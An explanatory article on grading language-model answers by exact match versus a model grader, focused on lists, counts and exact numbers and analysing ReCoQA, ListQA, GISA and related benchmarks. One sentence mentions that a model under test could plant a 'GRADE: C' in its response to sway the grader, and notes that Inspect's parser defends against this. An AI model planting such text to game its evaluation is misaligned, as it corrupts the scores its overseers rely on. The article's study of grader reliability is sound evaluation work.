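# Exact match and LLM-as-a-judge for grading language-model answers: lists, counts and exact numbers

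## What exact match and model graders compare

A benchmark for language models is a set of questions, each with a recorded correct answer, called the reference answer. To score a model, evaluators check whether each of its responses agrees with the reference answer. Checking by hand is slow, so they usually use an automatic grader. Exact match is a program that accepts a response only if it equals the reference answer after some fixed clean-up. A model grader, or LLM-as-a-judge, is a second language model used to judge the response. The two graders can give different results on answers that look easy to check, such as lists, counts and exact numbers.

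Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoQA*, built a benchmark of 29,270 questions about housing in eight Chinese cities, and it contains all three kinds:

- Which communities in Hangzhou have an average price of at most 25,000 yuan, lie within a kilometre of a certain primary school and are no more than 16 minutes from a certain department store? The reference answer is a list: Xinhuayuan, Xiangfu Jiayuan, Hongshan Yayuan.
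- How many shopping centres are there within two kilometres of the Xinyi Jinyushan Residence in Shenzhen? The reference answer is 18.
- What is the average price of all newly built communities for sale within three kilometres of a place called ccity, also in Shenzhen? The reference answer is 94664.25.

For each of these, exact match compares the response with the reference answer and returns 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. It doesn't use the question. For the shopping centres, it returns 1 for "18" and 0 for "19" or "eighteen". A model grader normally also receives the question and written grading instructions. It returns text such as "GRADE: C" (for correct), and a small program extracts the verdict. The response "There are eighteen shopping centres in that area" fails exact match but would very likely pass a model grader.

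### Exact match, step by step

The program first has to find the answer inside the response. Many evaluators tell the model to put its answer after a marker such as "Answer:" and keep only what follows. *BOS Summary* (2026) does this on QuAC, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and also deletes any text in which the model continues into the next turn of the dialogue. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has this step built in. According to UK AISI's documentation page *Scorers*, Inspect marks a response without the expected pattern as incorrect and notes that the format was invalid, so a response can contain the right number and still be marked incorrect because of its format.

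The next step is to clean up the text. The usual rules come from a reading-comprehension benchmark. Its paper, *SQuAD* (2016), describes ignoring punctuation and the articles *a*, *an* and *the*. Later versions also convert capitals to lower case and collapse repeated spaces. These rules make "The Eiffel Tower" equal "Eiffel Tower", an example from the documentation of DSPy, a programming framework for language models. They suit names better than figures, because deleting punctuation removes the decimal point. The number 94664.25 and an answer ten times too large, 946642.5, both become 9466425. Inspect has a separate numeric mode for this or a similar reason. Its reference manual, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, says this mode drops currency signs and thousands separators before comparing numbers.

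The last step is the comparison itself. Sekharan, Umapathy and Phadke (2026), in *SAGE-QA*, write it as a formula. Let ŷ be the extracted response, n the clean-up function and G the set of cleaned reference answers. The response then scores

e = max over all g in G of 1{n(ŷ) = g},

which is 1 if the cleaned response equals at least one member of G and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average of e over all questions, times 100.

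The members of G are alternative answers, not parts of one answer, so a response needs to match only one of them. DSPy and Inspect both treat a list of reference answers this way, which means list questions can be graded wrongly. If an evaluator enters the three Hangzhou communities as a list of references, the grader will accept "Xinhuayuan" alone as a complete answer.

### Four comparisons that share the name

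When the answer is a list, "equals" can mean several things. String equality compares two texts character by character. The other kinds of equality need a program that first splits each text into items and cleans up each item. Sequence equality then requires the same items in the same positions. Set equality requires the same distinct items and ignores order and repetition. Multiset equality ignores order but counts duplicates, so an item that occurs once in the reference answer must occur exactly once in the response. Set match is exact match by set equality, and it is the natural choice for the Hangzhou question.

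Here are the verdicts on three responses to that question, for a program that splits lists at commas and at "and":

| Response | String | Sequence | Set | Multiset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hongshan Yayuan, Xiangfu Jiayuan, Xinhuayuan | reject | reject | accept | accept |
| Xinhuayuan, Xiangfu Jiayuan and Hongshan Yayuan | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| Hongshan Yayuan, Xiangfu Jiayuan, Xinhuayuan, Xinhuayuan | reject | reject | accept | reject |

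The top row gives the reference answer in reverse order. The question asks only which communities qualify, so order doesn't matter, and string and sequence equality wrongly reject the answer. Order does matter in another ReCoQA question, which asks for the straight-line distances from one community to three shopping centres. The reference answer is 1.34, 1.17, 2.16, and a model replied 1.17, 1.34, 2.16, which assigns the first two distances to the wrong shopping centres. Sequence equality correctly rejects that response, but set equality accepts it.

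The term "exact match" does not always identify which comparison a paper used. Zhang and colleagues define their accuracy as a strict metric that requires all predicted items to exactly match the reference. This wording fits both sequence equality and set equality, so it doesn't specify whether the order of the items matters.

F1, a softer score that evaluators often report beside exact match, also uses multisets. *SQuAD*'s version treats the response and the reference answer as bags (multisets) of tokens, which are roughly words. Precision P is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in the response, recall R is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of tokens in the reference answer, and F1 = 2PR/(P + R). The reversed Hangzhou list scores 1. But "Xinhuayuan, Xiangfu Yayuan, Hongshan Jiayuan" also scores 1, even though it swaps the second halves of two names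 and so lists two communities that are not in the reference answer. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by computing F1 over whole items.

Raschka, who writes on building and evaluating language models, points out that grading by program doesn't have to be as strict as string matching. A program can parse two structured records and compare their fields regardless of order, or accept a number within a tolerance.

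### False accepts, false rejects and the turn to model graders

A false accept is a wrong response that a grader marks as correct, and a false reject is a correct response that it marks as wrong. Counting either requires a more reliable verdict for comparison, usually a person's. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model grader's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with the ratings of two people who could see the official answers. The grader and the people agreed that 61.20% of the answers were correct and 27.10% were incorrect. Another 0.90% were false accepts and 10.80% were false rejects. The grader therefore rejected 15% of the answers that people thought correct and accepted about 3% of those they thought wrong. Some of the answers it rejected were factually consistent with the official answer but less specific.

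Exact match tends to err by rejecting correct answers, even when people write them. Human testers for *Quasar* (2017), an early question-answering benchmark, lost points for entering "0" where the reference answer was "zero". When *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against other people's, only 77.0% matched exactly, and most of the mismatches arose because one person had included a phrase that another left out. Evaluators could tolerate these errors while systems copied short spans out of a passage.

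Models later began to answer in sentences, which exact match can mark wrong even when they are correct. For example, "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" fails against the reference answer "1995". Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) re-graded answers to 301 questions by hand in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgment. DPR, an older system that extracts short spans, rose only from 45.9% to 58.8%. Exact match therefore ranked DPR far above InstructGPT, although InstructGPT was more accurate by human judgment.

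Evaluators adopted model graders because a language model can ignore extra words in an answer. They did so especially for names and phrases, on which exact match is harshest. The early graders were not very good. When InstructGPT was used as a grader in the same study, its own answers scored 77.1%, and it accepted 30 long answers whose content the human graders could not support. GPT-4 accepted only 9 such answers. The following year, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, read 300 of a ChatGPT grader's verdicts and disagreed with two. Their benchmark, SimpleQA, admits only questions with a single, indisputable answer, which makes grading about as easy as it can be.

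### Inside a model grader's prompt

Kamalloo and colleagues used a four-line prompt with the question (what was Beijing previously called?), the reference answer (Peking), the response (Jicheng), and a final question about whether the response was correct. Prompts have since grown, but their parts are much the same. UK AISI's *Model Grading* describes the template in Inspect, which has slots for the question, the criterion (which holds the reference answer), the response and the instructions.

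A model grader's instructions define what counts as the same answer, as clean-up rules do in exact match. In *Cortex* (2026), the grader returns A if the response gives the same information as the reference answer and adds nothing contradictory, B if it is wrong, incomplete or contradictory, or adds a false claim, and C if it makes no real attempt. SimpleQA's grader uses the same three categories and calls a response correct if it fully contains the reference answer without contradicting it. For example, if the question asks which Dutch player scored from open play in a World Cup match, a response with the right name and the minutes of his goals passes, but one that names both him and a teammate fails.

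Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, wrote a more permissive prompt. A response matches if it has at least as much information as the reference answer, even if it adds other possible answers. For numbers, the difference between the two values divided by their mean must be under 1%. A price 900 yuan away from 94664.25 would pass this rule but fail exact match. A response that lists the three Hangzhou communities plus a fourth that does not qualify could also pass, but under *Cortex*'s instructions the fourth would be a false claim and the response would be graded B.

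Some graders don't receive all four parts. One from Sekharan and colleagues receives only the reference answers and the response, so it can't use the question to infer that the answer should be a number.

*Cortex* asks the grader for a single letter, while the prompt in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) requires step-by-step reasoning as well as a grade. Inspect also asks for reasoning by default. Its program reads only the last grade, so it ignores a "GRADE: C" quoted earlier or planted in the response by the model under test. If it finds no readable grade, it leaves the response unscored. UK AISI warns that verdicts on borderline answers can change from one run to the next, because graders often run with some randomness switched on. Switching it off reduces the variation but does not always remove it, whereas exact match always gives the same verdict on the same answer.

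### With and without the reference answer

A model grader that has a reference answer checks whether the response means the same as the reference. A model grader can also work without a reference, but it then has to establish whether the response is true, which can be nearly as hard as answering the question. Chandak and colleagues use "LLM-as-a-judge" only for grading without a reference and call grading with one "answer matching". Other authors, including Sekharan and colleagues, use "LLM-as-a-judge" for both.

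To measure the difference, Chandak and colleagues took a model's responses to the hardest questions in MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, where a rule-based program can supply the true verdicts. They reported agreement as Scott's π, which discounts agreement by chance:

π = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), with Pₑ = ((p + q)/2)² + (1 − (p + q)/2)².

Here Pₒ is the share of responses on which the two graders agree, and p and q are the shares that each grader marks correct. If 70% of responses are correct, a grader that approves everything agrees with the truth 70% of the time, but its π is about −0.18 because π discounts the agreement expected by chance.

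On this task, having the reference answer mattered far more than model size. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached a π of 0.98 with the reference answer and 0.72 without it. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 0.97 with the reference answer.

For questions with answers in ordinary language, the team graded about 800 responses by hand on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. They kept the questions that both human graders considered specific enough and uniquely answerable, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. When given the reference answer, the larger recent models agreed with a human grader about as well as the human graders agreed with each other. Without it they did clearly worse, and more than 80% of the strongest models' errors were wrong answers marked as correct.

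The advantage depends on the task. If a question asks for any network that contains a loop, checking for a loop is simple, but deciding whether the network is the same as a reference network can be very hard, and the reference leaves out many correct networks. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) makes the related point that graders that rely only on reference answers inherit any gaps in those answers.

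Sekharan and colleagues show how much a score can depend on what the grader is given. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.21 by exact match on 10,000 questions from SQuAD 2.0, about half of which the benchmark marks as unanswerable from the passage. The researchers then passed failed responses to a model grader that could give partial credit. When the grader compared these responses with the reference answers, the score rose to 92.81. When it was given the passage and question instead of the references, the score rose to 97.96, partly because the grader approved over 90% of the answers that the strongest models had given to questions marked unanswerable. Either the grader was too lenient or some of the benchmark's labels are wrong, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

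The figures from Chandak and colleagues are good evidence that a model grader should have the reference answer whenever one exists. They are weaker evidence about lists and counts, because the team reported agreement by benchmark and not by kind of answer. Even with a π of 0.98, a grader could regularly make mistakes on one format, such as the reordered lists and missing numbers that the model grader misjudged in ReCoQA.

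## The real-estate benchmark that set the two graders side by side

Zhang and colleagues graded the same ReCoQA responses by exact match and with a model grader, in a paper that appeared in April 2026 and that they presented in July at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They concluded that exact match was more reliable, and printed two cases that the model grader got wrong. These cases are clear and useful, but the scores published with them are weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests.

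### Where the questions and reference answers come from

The researchers wrote question templates with gaps for details such as the city, the housing community, the distance and the type of place, and filled them from a property database. Each template has a database query, and most also have a call to Amap, a Chinese map service. One question asks for the nearest shopping centre within two kilometres of Shidai Meiju, a community in Guangzhou. A program looks up the community's coordinates in the database, requests the shopping centres within that radius from the map service, and picks the nearest. A language model then reworded the questions to sound less like templates.

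Every reference answer is therefore the output of a program and has one recorded form. The researchers also saved the map service's results in advance, so a journey that took 16 minutes when they collected the data takes 16 minutes in every later test. With live traffic data, the reference answers would go out of date.

The benchmark has 7,488 simple questions, which need only the database. Its 7,766 compound and 14,016 multi-step questions also need the map service. To answer them all, the researchers built a system called HIRE-Agent. A supervisor passes work to a database agent, which writes queries, and to a map agent, which calls the map service. The supervisor then writes the final answer. The researchers ran the system with four open-weight models from 2024 and 2025: three Qwen models from Alibaba and GLM4.5-Air from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

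The supervisor's prompt makes grading easier by requiring the simplest possible answer and decimals rounded to two places. A typical correct response is therefore just a name, a number or a short list. Exact match is much more reliable on such responses than on the full sentences that InstructGPT wrote in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues.

### The two sets of scores

The model grader was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. The table gives each answering model's accuracy under both graders, as Zhang and colleagues reported it. The last column gives the difference as a number of test questions.

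| Answering model | Exact match | Model grader | Difference | In questions, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.6989 | 0.6992 | +0.0003 | +1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6707 | 0.6684 | −0.0023 | −7 |
| Qwen3-30B A3B | 0.8260 | 0.8229 | −0.0031 | −9 |
| GLM4.5-Air | 0.7336 | 0.7309 | −0.0027 | −8 |

The conversion assumes a test set of about 2,927 questions, a tenth of the benchmark. The published accuracies for the three question types fit a slightly larger set of 2,943 questions, because each then corresponds to a whole number of correct answers. The last column is the same for both sizes.

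These differences are small compared with the gaps between models. The closest two models are 0.0282 apart by exact match, about nine times the largest difference between the graders. Both graders rank the four models in the same order, so either would have been enough for ranking them.

The scores are probably close because most of the responses were easy to grade. The answering models could copy names from the same database that supplied the reference answers, so there was little need to reword them. Many of the errors were also obvious. Asked how many second-hand communities were for sale near a Nanjing hospital (the reference answer is 40), Qwen3-30B A3B replied that it could not obtain valid coordinates. Asked for three driving distances, Qwen3-8B made up 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8, where the reference answer was 6.49, 8.09 and 8.61. Any competent grader would reject both responses. With so many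 easy responses, a grader could do badly on one answer format and still produce nearly the same total score as the other grader.

### A reversed list and a missing number

In the first published case, the Hangzhou question, the response listed only the three communities in the reference answer, but in reverse order. GPT-OSS-120B marked it as incorrect.

This is a false reject. The researchers published the verdict without the grader's reasoning, so the cause is unknown. The grader may have read the reference answer as a sequence, its instructions may have required a strict match, or it may have made an error that it would not repeat on a second run.

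The second case is the question about shopping centres near the Xinyi Jinyushan Residence. The reference answer is 18. The response was only a list that began with Henggang Building Hone Shopping Mall and 2013 Times Square and ended with Tianhong Shopping Mall (Henggang Store). It gave no number, but GPT-OSS-120B graded it correct.

The map tool's output may explain such a response. When an agent requests nearby places of one type, the tool returns the number of places and a list of their names and distances. The answering model may have received the number 18 and given the names instead.

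Zhang and colleagues treat the verdict as a false accept because, in their view, only a specific number can answer a "how many" question. But they printed the response with an ellipsis in the middle, so a reader can't count the names. If the list had 18 entries, the grader may have counted them and found that the total matched the reference answer. If it had 15, the response was wrong even for someone willing to count the entries. Whether a bare list of the right length should pass depends on what the evaluator wants to measure.

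The researchers say these misjudgments were consistent across both kinds of question. They conclude that "Exact Match remains the most reliable evaluation metric" for a dataset that requires precise answers.

### How well the scores support the conclusion

Rejecting a correct list lowers the model grader's score, and accepting a bare list raises it. The table shows only the net gaps, so the +1 for Qwen2.5-72B could come from a single disagreement or from dozens that almost cancel. Zhang and colleagues don't report item-level disagreement, break the gaps down by question type, or identify which answering model wrote the two printed responses. They therefore support the word "consistent" with only one example of each error. GPT-OSS-120B may have rejected nearly every reordered list, or accepted most of them and failed on a few.

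Nobody graded the responses by hand, though people helped with other parts of the project. For example, estate-agency salespeople rated how natural the questions sounded before and after rewording. A disagreement between the two graders doesn't by itself show which one is wrong. Readers can mostly work that out from the question for the two printed cases, but for all the others the conclusion depends on exact match being right.

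That assumption could hide errors by exact match itself. If a response named the right shopping centre but left out "(Henggang Store)", exact match would reject it, and a model grader might well accept it. This would raise the model grader's score, just as a wrongly accepted bare list does, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the totals. The researchers write that the disagreements arise "primarily" in list and "how many" questions, so there may be other kinds, but they describe none. They report no disagreement over an exact figure such as an average price, where the rule about two decimal places would have removed most of the difficulty.

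The paper also leaves out the prompt for its grader, GPT-OSS-120B, though it includes the full system prompts of the supervisor, the database agent and the map agent. The researchers don't state whether the grader received the reference answer. It very probably did, since it could hardly have come so close to exact match on thousands of local prices and distances otherwise. Two short instructions to the grader might have prevented both errors: to ignore order unless the question depends on it, and to require a number for "how many" questions. The researchers didn't try a second prompt or a second grader, so their evidence covers only one model under unknown instructions.

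Whether the grader sees a list whole or item by item may matter as much as the wording of its prompt. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) also used GPT-OSS-120B, but had it grade lists item by item after finding that verdicts on whole lists correlated poorly with human judgment.

The gaps could also come from chance. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) state in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* accompanying their paper that all their results come from single runs, because repeated calls to language models cost too much. They give no error bars. If both graders scored the same saved responses, variation in the answering models would not affect the comparison, but variation in the model grader would. A second round of grading could change a few verdicts, and the two scores differ by only a few verdicts. Exact match always gives the same verdict on the same response, an advantage that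 doesn't depend on the two published cases.

The test also contained few partly correct lists. Under HIRE-Agent, the F1 score, which gives partial credit, was only 0.0023 to 0.0034 higher than exact-match accuracy, depending on the model. The partial credit added up to about seven to ten fully correct answers per model, and none of it came from the simple questions. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how GPT-OSS-120B grades a list with one item missing or one too many.

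### A list whose order matters

The researchers define exact match only as requiring all predicted items to match. A program that compared strings or sequences would have wrongly rejected the reversed Hangzhou list, as the LLM judge did, but the researchers present the case as a disagreement between the two graders. Unless the researchers judged the response by eye, their program must have used set match or a multiset comparison, at least for this question.

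The same rule fails on the question about straight-line distances to three shopping centres. Qwen3-8B answered 1.17, 1.34, 2.16 instead of 1.34, 1.17, 2.16. The agents under the supervisor had returned the correct distances, but the supervisor reordered them when it wrote the final answer. The new order happens to run from shortest to longest.

Zhang and colleagues list this response among the model's errors, so they agree that order matters here. The table shows this case with the two they used against the model grader. The correct verdict for the bare list follows their rule that a count must be a number.

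| Response | Correct verdict | Sequence equality | Set match | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three communities, reversed | accept | reject | accept | reject |
| Three distances, first two swapped | reject | reject | accept | not reported |
| Names of shopping centres in place of 18 | reject | reject | reject | accept |

Neither form of exact match grades all three correctly. If the researchers applied set match to every list, their exact-match scores may include some wrong answers marked correct, like the swapped distances. They don't report how their program graded the distances or print its code.

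In the two list questions, "which communities" calls for a collection, while a request for the distances to three named places calls for one number per place. Exact match doesn't use the question, so someone has to tell the program which comparison to make. A model grader is given the question and could in principle work out the rule from it, although GPT-OSS-120B failed to do so for the Hangzhou list.

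For ReCoQA, the program could choose the rule using the benchmark's records. Every question comes from a template and has one or more of 16 intent labels for the kind of information requested. An evaluator could decide once for each template whether order matters, and the program could then apply sequence equality to the distances and set match to the communities.

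## Grading lists: order, missing items and extra items

A correct list can be in a different order from the reference answer, and a wrong list can leave items out, include wrong ones, or both. A single verdict on the whole list doesn't show which of these happened. Several recent benchmarks therefore grade lists in steps. The question writer records whether order counts, a program splits the response into items and pairs them with the reference items, and a formula computes a score from the pairs. A model grader can help with the pairing without judging the whole list.

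### Recording whether order counts

*GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 373 questions written for AI agents that search the web. The answer is a single item for 22 questions, a set for 50, an ordered list for 48 and a table for 253. A question with an ordered list as its answer must include the sorting rule, such as alphabetical by name. A question with a table as its answer must specify the column to sort by, plus further columns to break ties. The question therefore specifies which order to use, and a program can grade all four types without a model grader.

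Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also had their question writers record whether the answer needs to be in order. Of the 9,045 questions in ListQA, 1,319 (14.6%) are tagged as needing an ordered answer. Some of these questions only imply the order. For example, a question about the first eight presidents of the US Senate needs a chronological list, although this isn't stated. A question about the artists who were nominated for a certain award in 2022 but didn't win isn't tagged.

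An implied order is harder to grade fairly, because a model that can produce the right sequence may not do so unless told that order counts. For their order scores, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran used a second prompt that tells the answering model to follow any natural order in the question. The reference answers also need checking, since validators flagged 144 of about 10,000 draft questions and answers for items in the wrong order.

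A scoring method can ignore order even when the question requires it. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) defines all its scores on sets, which have no order, yet one of its 900 questions asks for the names of certain botanists in the order in which their papers appear in a library's collection. The instructions for the model grader mention that order "might not matter unless specified otherwise", but the grader's output has no field for recording that a complete list is in the wrong order.

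### Splitting a response into items

In *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) ask models to list every member of a fixed group. The reference answers to these 1,183 questions contain between 5 and 161 items. The grading program splits each response at commas, semicolons and line breaks. For a question on the parts of the alimentary tract, the response "mouth, pharynx and esophagus" would give only two items, "mouth" and "pharynx and esophagus", because the program doesn't split at "and". Splitting there too would break up "Trinidad and Tobago", just as splitting at commas already breaks up "Washington, D.C."

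A fixed output format avoids most of these problems. ListQA's prompt asks for a numbered list, and GISA's asks for tab-separated text. However, correct content outside the format may get no credit. One ListQA response named three undefeated college basketball teams with their records, then explained in a sentence below the list how each team's tournament ended. All three results counted as missing. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran intend this because they want to measure knowledge and formatting together, but an evaluator interested only in knowledge would mark correct facts as wrong.

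The splitting program can also introduce errors. The published ListQA pattern matches a line break followed by a number, a full stop and a space. A response that starts with "1." has no line break before the number, so it would lose its first item unless the program adds a line break at the start.

Each item then needs the same clean-up as a single answer. Zhu and colleagues convert text to lower case and delete spaces. For numbers, they remove currency signs and thousands separators and turn percentages into decimals, so "$1,200" matches "1200" and "45%" matches "0.45". They keep the decimal point, which the usual rules from *SQuAD* remove.

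Whether to remove duplicates depends on the question. Zhang, Meng and colleagues remove them from both lists, which suits groups whose members are all different. Removing duplicates would be wrong for a question about the winners of the last five tournaments, where the correct answer may include the same team twice. Removing identical text also misses items repeated under another name, such as "Holland" and "the Netherlands".

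### Matching items one to one

One-to-one matching pairs each response item with at most one reference item, and each reference item with at most one response item. Otherwise, a response could list the same country under three names and receive credit three times.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues begin with exact match. Their program pairs all items that are identical after clean-up, and these pairs are final. A model grader, Qwen3-30B, then compares each remaining response item with the reference list and returns true or false. It is instructed to accept aliases, abbreviations, translations and small spelling differences, and to return "false" when in doubt. The program pairs each approved item with a reference item that is still free. This is fallback grading applied to single items, so the model grader can never reject an item that matches exactly.

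The method could give full marks to a response that misses an item, because the grader's verdict doesn't identify the matching reference item. Suppose the reference answer is Netherlands and Belgium, and the response is "Netherlands, Holland". The first item matches exactly. The grader correctly returns true for "Holland" because it means the same as Netherlands, but the only free reference item is Belgium. If the program pairs "Holland" with Belgium, the response gets full marks without mentioning Belgium. The published description doesn't rule this out. An evaluator could prevent it by having the grader return the name of the matching item.

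Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran pair the items first and grade them afterwards:

1. A program measures the word overlap between every response item and every reference item. The measure is ROUGE-1, an F1 score over words.
2. An algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap.
3. GPT-OSS-120B receives the question and one pair at a time, and grades the response item as correct or incorrect.
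4. Response items without a partner count as incorrect.

The second step finds the pairing with the highest total overlap, which can differ from the result of repeatedly taking the best remaining pair. Suppose response item X overlaps 0.8 with reference item A and 0.7 with B, while Y overlaps 0.6 with A and not at all with B. Taking the best pair first matches X with A and leaves Y with B, for a total of 0.8. The optimal pairing matches X with B and Y with A, for a total of 1.3. Pairing items before grading them also reduces the number of model calls. With five items on each side, the grader needs 5 calls instead of the 25 needed to compare every combination.

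The grader also never receives the list's order. For the reversed Hangzhou list in ReCoQA, GPT-OSS-120B would get three pairs of identical names, so it couldn't wrongly treat the reference answer as ordered.

Word overlap can miss a correct item that shares no word with the reference. In a worked example from ListQA, a film title that shares no words with any reference title stays unpaired and is marked incorrect without a model call. "NYC" would fail against "New York City" in the same way. Such cases seem to be rare in ListQA, whose items are mostly short names, dates and titles. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked 3,313 pairings by hand and found 3,303 correct. When they replaced word overlap with sentence embeddings, which compare texts by meaning, the overall scores of two models changed by less than 0.002. Word overlap could do worse on a benchmark with many translated names.

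### Missing items, extra items and the perfect set

Precision, recall and F1 work as in *SQuAD*'s token-based score, but count whole items. With m correct pairs, |S| items in the response and |G| items in the reference answer,

P = m / |S|, R = m / |G|, and F1 = 2m / (|S| + |G|).

Extra items lower the precision P, and missing items lower the recall R. Set match is stricter and requires m = |S| = |G|.

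If the reference answer is A, B, C, D and the response is B, C, D, three items match. Precision is 3/3 = 1, recall is 3/4 = 0.75, and F1 is 6/7, or about 0.857. Set match rejects the response.

F1 doesn't show whether a model tends to omit correct items or add wrong ones. A response that gives all four correct items plus six wrong ones has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.571. A response with only two of the four items and no wrong ones has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.667. The short list scores higher on F1, but a user who plans to check every item may prefer the long one. Precision and recall are therefore worth reporting alongside F1. Recall alone is easy to exploit, since a response that names all 50 US states has perfect recall on any question about which states meet a condition.

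The choice between F1 and set match changes scores greatly. On GISA's set questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning had an average F1 of 64.86% but gave a perfect set only 28% of the time. Gupta and colleagues divide responses into four categories, which helps to explain such gaps. The table shows the share of responses in each category for the two best systems they tested. The partly correct shares are what remains after subtracting the three published figures from 100%.

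| Category | What the response contains | Gemini Deep Research | GPT-5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | Every reference item and nothing else | 66.09% | 65.18% |
| Correct with extraneous answers | Every reference item plus at least one other | 10.30% | 8.12% |
| Partially correct | Some reference items but not all, with or without others | 13.66% | 12.57% |
| Fully incorrect | No reference items | 9.95% | 14.13% |

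The two systems gave fully correct responses almost equally often, but GPT-5 Pro gave responses with no correct items noticeably more often. "Correct with extraneous answers" also covers questions with a single answer. If a model names both Brazil and Italy as the winner of the 1994 World Cup, Gupta and colleagues treat the response as a failure, although a grader using Chandak and colleagues' permissive prompt could accept it. The category doesn't distinguish one extra item from thirty, so precision is still useful alongside it.

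An item graded as extra is sometimes correct but missing from the reference answer. Each ListQA reference answer comes from a single Wikipedia table, so a correct item that the table lacks counts against a model that gives it. Missing items were common in the drafts, where validators flagged them 532 times. After corrections, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran audited 481 questions and found errors in 8 (1.7%). But they compared the answers with the same tables, so they couldn't find items missing from the tables.

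### Partial credit for order

If order counts and there is no partial credit, sequence equality is enough. For partial credit, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran pair items by position instead of using the optimal pairing, matching the first response item with the first reference item and so on. GPT-OSS-120B grades the pairs as before, and the program computes F1 from its grades.

Zhu and colleagues instead compute an order score,

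order score = 2M / T,

where T is the total number of items in both lists and M is the number that a standard Python tool, SequenceMatcher, can match in order. The tool finds the longest unbroken run of items that occurs in both lists, then searches the parts to the left and right of it in the same way. The researchers had considered ranking-biased overlap, an existing measure for comparing rankings, but it can't handle duplicates, which some responses contained.

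The two methods can give very different results:

| Reference answer | Response | F1, ignoring order | F1, by position | Order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | B, C, D | 0.857 | 0 | 0.857 |
| A, B, C, D | E, A, B, C, D | 0.889 | 0 | 0.889 |
| A, B, C, D | B, A, C, D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A, B, C | C, B, A | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

In the top row, the response leaves out A, so every other item moves up one place and nothing matches by position. But B, C and D are still in the right order, so SequenceMatcher matches them as one run, which gives M = 3, T = 7 and a score of 6/7. In the reversed list, the longest matching run is one item. Once SequenceMatcher has matched that item, no further match is possible on either side of it, so M = 1 and the score is 2/6.

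F1 can also be written as 2m/T, so if both scores treat duplicates alike, F1 and the order score differ only because of items that are present but out of sequence. Pairing by position doesn't separate order errors from omissions, so ListQA's lower scores by position may reflect both. On the 1,319 ordered questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.5% when order was ignored and 43.1% by position. The three other models tested lost 10 to 12 points.

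Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran attribute the drop to models giving correct items in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 mini did this when asked for the first five numbers that the Houston Rockets retired, in order of ceremony. It gave all five but put only one in the right place. However, a model with an F1 of about 55% also leaves out or adds many items, and a single such error near the top can shift everything below it. The drop therefore probably overstates how often models get the order wrong.

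On GISA, the order score was only 0.5 to 2.8 points below F1 for each of the 16 systems tested. Some of the contrast comes from the questions, because GISA's questions include the sorting rule, and sorting names alphabetically doesn't require knowing any dates.

### One verdict for the list, or one for each item

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran report that whole-list verdicts correlate poorly with human judgment, but they publish no figures for this. They argue that a model grader given the full list tends to accept it if most of the items look plausible, and so overlooks a single wrong or missing item, which would produce false accepts. The reversed list in ReCoQA is another failure of whole-list grading, but it was a false reject, so it doesn't support this explanation.

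In *Judging the Judges* (2024), Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues collected nine models' answers to 400 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA benchmark. They compared human verdicts with those of 13 graders: 11 language models, exact match, and a program that checks whether the response contains a reference answer. The model graders marked each response only "correct" or "incorrect", so they applied whole-list grading to answers with several items.

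The researchers also labelled the errors in 900 responses from a small Llama model and counted how many of the wrong ones two of the best graders caught. They illustrated the error types with a question about the five Tudor monarchs other than Lady Jane Grey.

| Error | Example | GPT-4 Turbo caught | Llama 3 70B caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect entity | James I in place of Henry VIII | 98.3% | 96.6% |
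| Too many entities | All five monarchs plus James I | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few entities | Henry VII, Edward VI, Mary I and James I | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Under-specified | Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary and Elizabeth | 33.9% | 23.3% |

Both graders wrongly accepted lists with too few entities more often than lists with too many, which fits the argument that whole-list grading overlooks omissions. But there were very few such lists. The published shares of each error type fit a total of about 405 wrong responses, which would mean ten with too few entities and eleven with too many. The 20-point gap between the two graders on lists with too few entities would then come from two responses. The example of such a list also contains a wrong monarch, which could make it easier to reject than a list that only leaves items out. Both graders are also far behind current models. The results are a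 reason to test graders on missing items, but they don't provide a usable error rate for current graders.

Thakur and colleagues changed the order of the reference answers in the grader's prompt. The larger graders' verdicts mostly stayed the same, while most of the smaller graders were less consistent. In TriviaQA, these reference answers are alternative ways to answer one question, and the responses stayed the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how a grader treats a response that gives a correct list in a new order.

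In another of their tests, some graders marked a few responses wrong even though the responses were copied word for word from the reference answers. The exact-match step in KnowledgeBerg prevents this error, but grading item by item doesn't if every pair goes to the model, as in ListQA.

### How well item-by-item grading agrees with people

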